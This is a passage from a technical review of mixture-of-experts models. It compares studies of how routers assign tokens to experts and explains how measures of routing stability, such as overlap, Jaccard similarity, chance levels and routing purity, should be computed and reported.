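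Nandakumar and colleagues therefore trained small one-layer networks on sentences built from a database of facts. They compared ordinary next-word training, the same training with load balancing, and a version with a task-routing loss:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{w_i}$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and w<sub>i</sub> is the router's softmax weight for the expert the researchers assigned to token i's task. A token's loss is about 0.11 if the assigned expert has a weight of 0.9, and 1.95 if the weight is spread evenly over seven experts.

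With 20 tasks and seven experts, ordinary training and load balancing both gave diffuse routing, with no clear link between tasks and experts. The task-routing loss sent each task mostly to one expert. Accuracy with this loss was 91.2 per cent, against 89.6 with ordinary training and 90.1 with load balancing.

The loss rewards clear routing, so the result shows only that the router can learn the labels it was given. Routing was diffuse under ordinary training, which suggests that tasks aren't a natural division for the network. The researchers also didn't block experts to check whether each one holds the facts of its tasks. Each expert has only ten neurons, too few for the proof's method of memorising a table, so the trained networks must work differently. Ordinary text has no task labels, so someone would have to supply them.

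### When training can find the groups by itself

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, prove that training can discover a hidden division without labels, under strict conditions. Their data come from C clusters, each a Gaussian cloud of points around its own centre. The target for a point x in cluster c is

$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c\, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_{c} s_c = 0$$

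Each cluster has its own function f<sub>c</sub>, which depends on one direction w<sub>c</sub>. All clusters also share a function g, whose coefficients cancel out across clusters. If g has a positive coefficient in one cluster and a negative one in another, a single network receives opposite training signals and, in the case Kawata and colleagues analyse, never learns g's direction w<sub>g</sub>. A mixture of experts can separate the clusters first, so that each expert receives g with only one sign and can learn it.

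For C clusters, the proof requires on the order of C log C experts, so that every cluster gets at least one expert whose random starting weights happen to suit it slightly better than the others. Training has four separate phases. The experts learn while the router stays fixed, then the router learns from the differences between them, then the experts start again with the new routing, and finally their output weights are fitted. Language models normally train all these parts together, and their text doesn't come in well-separated Gaussian clusters. Kawata and colleagues illustrate the theory with just two clusters and eight experts.

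In this setting, separate runs should find the same clusters because the data determine them, but which experts serve each cluster depends on the random initialization. Routing would then be stable once the experts are relabelled. However, several experts can end up serving one cluster, so a one-to-one matching of experts between runs could still fail.

### Very many experts, or sparser ones

Another approach is to use so many experts that each can specialise narrowly. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Monet*, as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which they criticise for reducing a model's performance. *Monet* has 262,144 experts per layer and identifies each by a pair of keys, one from each of two lists of 512.

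Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this design against their own, MoE-X, in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. MoE-X has eight experts per layer and runs two of them. It changes an ordinary mixture in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets negative activations to exactly zero, and its router picks the experts it estimates will have the fewest active neurons.

They trained small models on records of chess games, where the position on the board provides a correct answer to compare with. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board:

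| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210–0.212 | 0.283–0.312 | 0.482–0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X without its special router | not given | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet's many experts did not reduce its performance in the chess test, but they were harder to read than a dense network. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet's paired keys prevent experts from being selected independently. Chess may also be an unfair test for a design meant to separate kinds of knowledge in text. Nearly all of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction over an ordinary mixture came from ReLU, and the new router added only 0.011. The gain is therefore little evidence of whether MoE-X's routes are readable.

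The small version of MoE-X had a worse perplexity on web text than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model (19.42 compared with 18.36, where lower is better), but the medium version had a better one (14.78 compared with 15.43). Both versions beat GPT-2, but they also used more parameters per token.

### A record of what influenced the router

Experts can also stay as they are while the router keeps better records. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, give the routers a shared memory of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. After each layer, the network adds an update Δs to this memory. If q<sub>a</sub> and q<sub>b</sub> are the weights with which the router in layer L reads the memory for experts a and b, the memory's effect on the choice between them is an exact sum over earlier layers:

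$$(q_a - q_b) \cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell < L} (q_a - q_b) \cdot \Delta s_\ell$$

If three earlier layers contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the memory favours expert a by 0.7, and we can see which layers were responsible. In two families of models with about 1.4 billion parameters, trained from three seeds each, the memory added less than 1 per cent to the computation and changed perplexity by an average of +0.19 per cent in one family and −0.06 per cent in the other. Removing the memory's contribution changed the chosen pair of experts in 88 per cent of decisions in one family and 70 per cent in the other.

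The router also receives the ordinary hidden state, and the sum leaves that influence out. Javat and Kazakov say their record is not a complete causal explanation, and a gradient-based score better predicted the effect of removing an update. The entries also have no assigned meaning. They can show that layer 3 favoured expert a, but a person would still have to find out what layer 3 had detected in the text.

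## Why the measures of stability disagree

Routing looks almost perfectly stable in some experiments and almost completely unstable in others. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers changed, what they compared and how they counted agreement.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Unit compared | Statistic | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Starting weights | Tasks, design | Cost of each task's route | Correlation | 0 | 0.03 in the baseline, 0.71 with the scaled charge, 0.51 with dropout as well |
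| Tang and colleagues | Seed | Teachers, design | Each expert's use by teacher, relabelled | Heatmaps judged by eye | Not given | Similar pattern |
| *MoE Pretraining* | Layout | Seed, data | Set of 4 of 16 experts | Share of identical sets | 0.05% | 8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Training time | Run, text | Set of 8 of 64 experts | Overlap with final set | 12.5% | Up to about 60% early on, up to about 80% later |
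| Kang and colleagues | Training time | Run, text | Set of 8 experts | Overlap with final set | About 13% | Over 70% in most layers by the midpoint |
| Jha and colleagues | 200 training steps | Run, text | Top expert of 64 | Share unchanged | 1.6% | Over 95% at the end |
| Wang and colleagues, on the standing committee | Subject | Model, last token | Top experts of each subject's average | Jaccard | 0.03–0.07 | 0.87 |
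| *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* | Words before "bank" | Model, token | Set of experts | Jaccard | Under 0.01 | 0.14–0.33 |
| Gu and colleagues | Layer | Model, token | Set of 4 of 16 experts, relabelled | Jaccard | 0.16 before relabelling | 0.48, or 0.79 with shared routers |
| Ye and colleagues | Word, language | Model, path | Nine-layer path | Meaning, judged from examples | Not given | Coherent groups |

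In this table, only Cook and colleagues and Tang and colleagues compared different seeds, and neither team checked which experts individual inputs used.

### Six tokens in three training runs

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. We train it three times and send the same six tokens through each version:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in run A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
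| Expert in run B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert in run C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Runs A and B assign the same expert number to one of the six tokens. But if we rename B's expert 3 as 1, its expert 1 as 2 and its expert 2 as 3, the runs agree on all six. Run C also agrees with A on one token, but no renaming makes them agree on more than three.

Three matches out of six is fewer than we would expect by chance. If we shuffle run B's assignments among the tokens and choose the best renaming each time, about four tokens match on average. All six match in only one of 45 equally likely groupings, so the full agreement between A and B would rarely happen by chance.

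We can also avoid the renaming by checking which tokens share an expert. In run A, tokens 1 and 2 share an expert, and so do tokens 3 and 4. Run B keeps both pairs together, while run C splits both.

The entropy of expert use is calculated like path entropy, but from each expert's share of the tokens. It is 1.92 bits in every run here, because two experts always receive two tokens each and the other two receive one each. A difference in entropy would show that two runs use their experts differently, but runs with equal entropy can still send different tokens to each expert.

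The cost score of Cook and colleagues also does not record which experts were used, and correlating the scores between networks removes their overall level. If three tasks score 200, 400 and 600 in one network and 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 in another, the correlation is 1, even though the second network gives much more weight to large experts on every task.

*Beyond Routing* (2026) compares experts by what they represent instead of by their assigned numbers. The researchers trained image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, using ten seeds for each. They measured how similarly each expert represents different images, then grouped experts from all the runs by these patterns of similarity. Two experts can match even if their neurons are in a different order.

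But the researchers also found that the patterns were very similar across experts in general, even when different images activated those experts most strongly. A match between two runs is therefore informative only if it is closer than the match between different experts in one run. Even a closer match doesn't show that the two routers send the same images to the matching experts.

### Three ways to count a partial match

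When a model runs several experts per token, two routing decisions can partly agree. Suppose one run chooses experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for a token and another chooses 1, 2, 3 and 5. They share three of four experts, so the overlap is 75 per cent. The Jaccard similarity is 0.6, because three of the five distinct experts are shared, and exact agreement is zero, because the two sets are not identical.

If every set has the same size, we can convert an overlap o into a Jaccard similarity:

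$$J = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

By this formula, the 60 per cent overlap that Muennighoff and colleagues found early in training corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. The conversion is exact for one pair of sets, or when we pool all the choices before dividing, but not for an average of separate Jaccard scores.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) defines both versions, the average of per-token scores and the pooled score, for comparing checkpoints. Suppose two tokens use four experts each. If one token keeps all four from one checkpoint to the next and the other keeps none, the per-token scores average 0.5. If each token keeps two, they average 0.33. The pooled score is 0.33 in both cases, because the checkpoints share 4 of 12 distinct token–expert pairs. A gap between the two versions therefore means that the changes are concentrated on some tokens.

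In the threshold design, an expert runs whenever its score for a token exceeds a threshold, so some tokens get no routed expert. The averaged version counts a token as full agreement if it gets none at either checkpoint. If each of the 16 experts independently took a random sixteenth of the tokens, 36 per cent of tokens would get none. Two unrelated routers would then both assign no expert to 13 per cent of tokens, and the averaged version would count these as full agreement. The pooled version ignores them.

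The researchers chose the pooled version for their main results because it separated the designs most clearly, and they report that a different measure gave broadly the same ranking. The interval between checkpoints mattered more than the choice of measure. Ordinary top-k routing was very consistent between nearby checkpoints but less consistent than threshold routing over the longest intervals, which a study of only neighbouring checkpoints would have missed.

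### What two unrelated routers would score

The same score can mean different things in different models because the chance level depends on how many experts there are and how many run:

| Measure | Sets that share 3 of 4 | Two random sets of 4 from 16 | Two random sets of 8 from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 75% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Jaccard | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Exact agreement | 0 | 1 in 1,820 | 1 in 4.4 billion |

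Xin's 92 per cent disagreement still leaves 8 per cent of decisions matching exactly, about 150 times what chance would give. If the overlap is about 53 per cent, as roughly calculated earlier, routing is 37 per cent of the way from chance to full agreement.

*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of their paper on word meanings. It already uses their correction for chance to compare DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts with Mixtral's eight. The corrected result still depends on the measure. If two sets of four experts in a 16-expert layer have three in common, their corrected overlap is 0.67 but their corrected Jaccard similarity is 0.52.

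Other adjustments meant to make models comparable can still leave scores that depend on k, the number of experts activated per token. *DBES* (2026), a set of measures of expert specialisation, divides each expert's share of all activations by k/E, where E is the number of experts. With an even load, each expert's share is 1/E, so its score is 1/k, which is 0.5 in Mixtral and 0.125 in OLMoE. Dividing by 1/E would give 1 in both.

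Chance agreement also can't explain every difference between models. Jha and colleagues report lower stability in models with more experts and attribute it to the larger number of experts to choose from. But correcting 95 per cent agreement for chance gives 94.7 per cent with 16 experts and 95.0 per cent with 128. A more likely reason is that near-ties are more common when there are more experts, as they are in Xin's models.

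### When some experts are busier than others

These chance levels assume that the router uses all experts equally. If expert e runs on a share u<sub>e</sub> of tokens in both of the runs we compare, two unrelated routers have an expected overlap of

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_e u_e^2$$

With 8 of 64 experts chosen for each token and an even load, the expected overlap is again 12.5 per cent. If 16 popular experts instead fill six of the eight places on average, and the other 48 fill two, each popular expert runs on 37.5 per cent of tokens and each of the others on about 4 per cent. The expected overlap then rises to 29 per cent.

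A permutation test accounts for how many tokens each expert actually receives. Researchers keep the routing decisions from both runs but shuffle which token each decision in the second run belongs to. Each expert still receives the same number of tokens, but the link between the runs is removed. Researchers repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled score reaches the real one. If the real comparison relabels the experts, they must search for the best labels again after every shuffle. Tokens in one document tend to share experts, so it would be safer to shuffle whole documents of similar length than single tokens.

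*RoMod* (2026) applies such a test to a model that detects unusual events in video. The researchers shuffled the event categories of 23,582 clips 2,000 times. For every pair of categories, the real labels produced a larger difference in routing than any shuffle did, so the p-value was 0.0005, the smallest the test allows. But with so many clips, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers note that the categories don't necessarily use separate experts, and that several pairs overlap substantially.

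Uneven load also affects measures of specialisation. An expert that receives few tokens may seem specialised in one topic by chance, so Herbst and colleagues compare each expert's specialisation score with that of a simulated random expert.

### Averages and single tokens

Average expert use can match across subjects even when individual tokens use different experts. Suppose a layer runs one of four experts per token, and in both physics and law the same four experts process 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the tokens, respectively. The two most used experts are the same in both subjects, so the Jaccard similarity between the two pairs is 1. But a random physics token and a random law token use the same expert only 30 per cent of the time.

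This is one reason why Wang and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.87 between subjects, while the expert sets for "bank" in two phrases have a similarity of only 0.14 to 0.33. The two results also come from different models, and the second is a single example.

The reverse can happen when experts are almost equally busy. Suppose experts 1 and 2 each handle 26 per cent of a text's tokens at one checkpoint, and experts 3 and 4 each handle 24 per cent. At the next checkpoint, the shares are swapped. Only 4 per cent of the tokens need to move for this to happen, so 96 per cent may have kept their expert. Yet the Jaccard similarity between the two busiest experts at each checkpoint is zero, because the two pairs have no expert in common. Comparing the shares themselves would show how small the change was.

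### A test bed with a known division

All these measures compare one set of routing decisions with another, so they can't show whether either is good. *MoE Routing Testbed* adds a reference that the researchers designed. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The standard model has a single mixture-of-experts layer and runs 4 of 32 experts, so each language can have four experts of its own.

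The reference router enforces this division only for tokens that clearly belong to one language. Digits, punctuation and other shared tokens can go to any expert. The loss was lowest when the router restricted about half of the tokens to their language's group, and that model beat all the learned routers the researchers tested. Forcing every token into its language's group gave the worst results.

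The main measure, routing purity, uses only the language-specific tokens:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and f<sub>i</sub><sup>d</sup> is the part of that share in language d. An expert that receives 700 German tokens, 200 Thai and 100 Hindi has a purity of 0.7. With eight languages, the most common one must make up at least an eighth of an expert's tokens, so the minimum purity for an expert that receives any tokens is 0.125, not 1/E (about 0.03) as the paper states.

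A second measure, expert utilisation, shows how evenly the router uses the experts:

$$\text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

If two of four experts each receive half of the tokens, utilisation is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. Together, the two measures can distinguish a router that separates the languages from one that only keeps all its experts in use.

Across the 98 configurations, a combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss on the multilingual text, so models with purer and more even routing tended to predict that text better. When the researchers trained the same configurations on an ordinary data mix, the correlation between the score from the multilingual text and the loss on the ordinary mix was only −0.28. A small model's loss on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how well its router divides these languages.

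Limiting how many tokens an expert can accept also reduced specialisation. With such limits, the best models balanced their load strongly over small groups of tokens, because otherwise they had to drop too many. In models with several mixture-of-experts layers, purity was low in the first and very high in the last, so an average over layers would not describe either one accurately.

Routing purity needs no relabelling because it doesn't matter which experts serve German, as long as their tokens are German. This also limits it as a measure of stability. In these models, purity levelled off after 25 to 30 per cent of training, but tokens could have kept moving among the four German experts without affecting it. Two seeds could also reach the same purity while dividing the German tokens differently. The researchers could measure this difference by training the same configuration from several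 seeds and counting how often pairs of German tokens share experts in each run.

### What to report

A report of routing stability should state:

- what changed between the comparisons and what stayed fixed, including the hardware and the layout;
- how many runs it covers and how much they vary. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), accuracy ranged from 58 to 72 per cent across six seeds of one model;
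- how many experts each layer has, how many the router chooses, and how evenly it uses them. The same paper warns that a layer with seven experts may effectively use fewer than two;
- which tokens and layers it includes, and whether it averages before or after comparing them;
- how it matches experts between runs, and whether it measures agreement on different text from the text used for matching;
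- the average overlap as well as exact agreement, with the score that shuffled routing gets under the same procedure.
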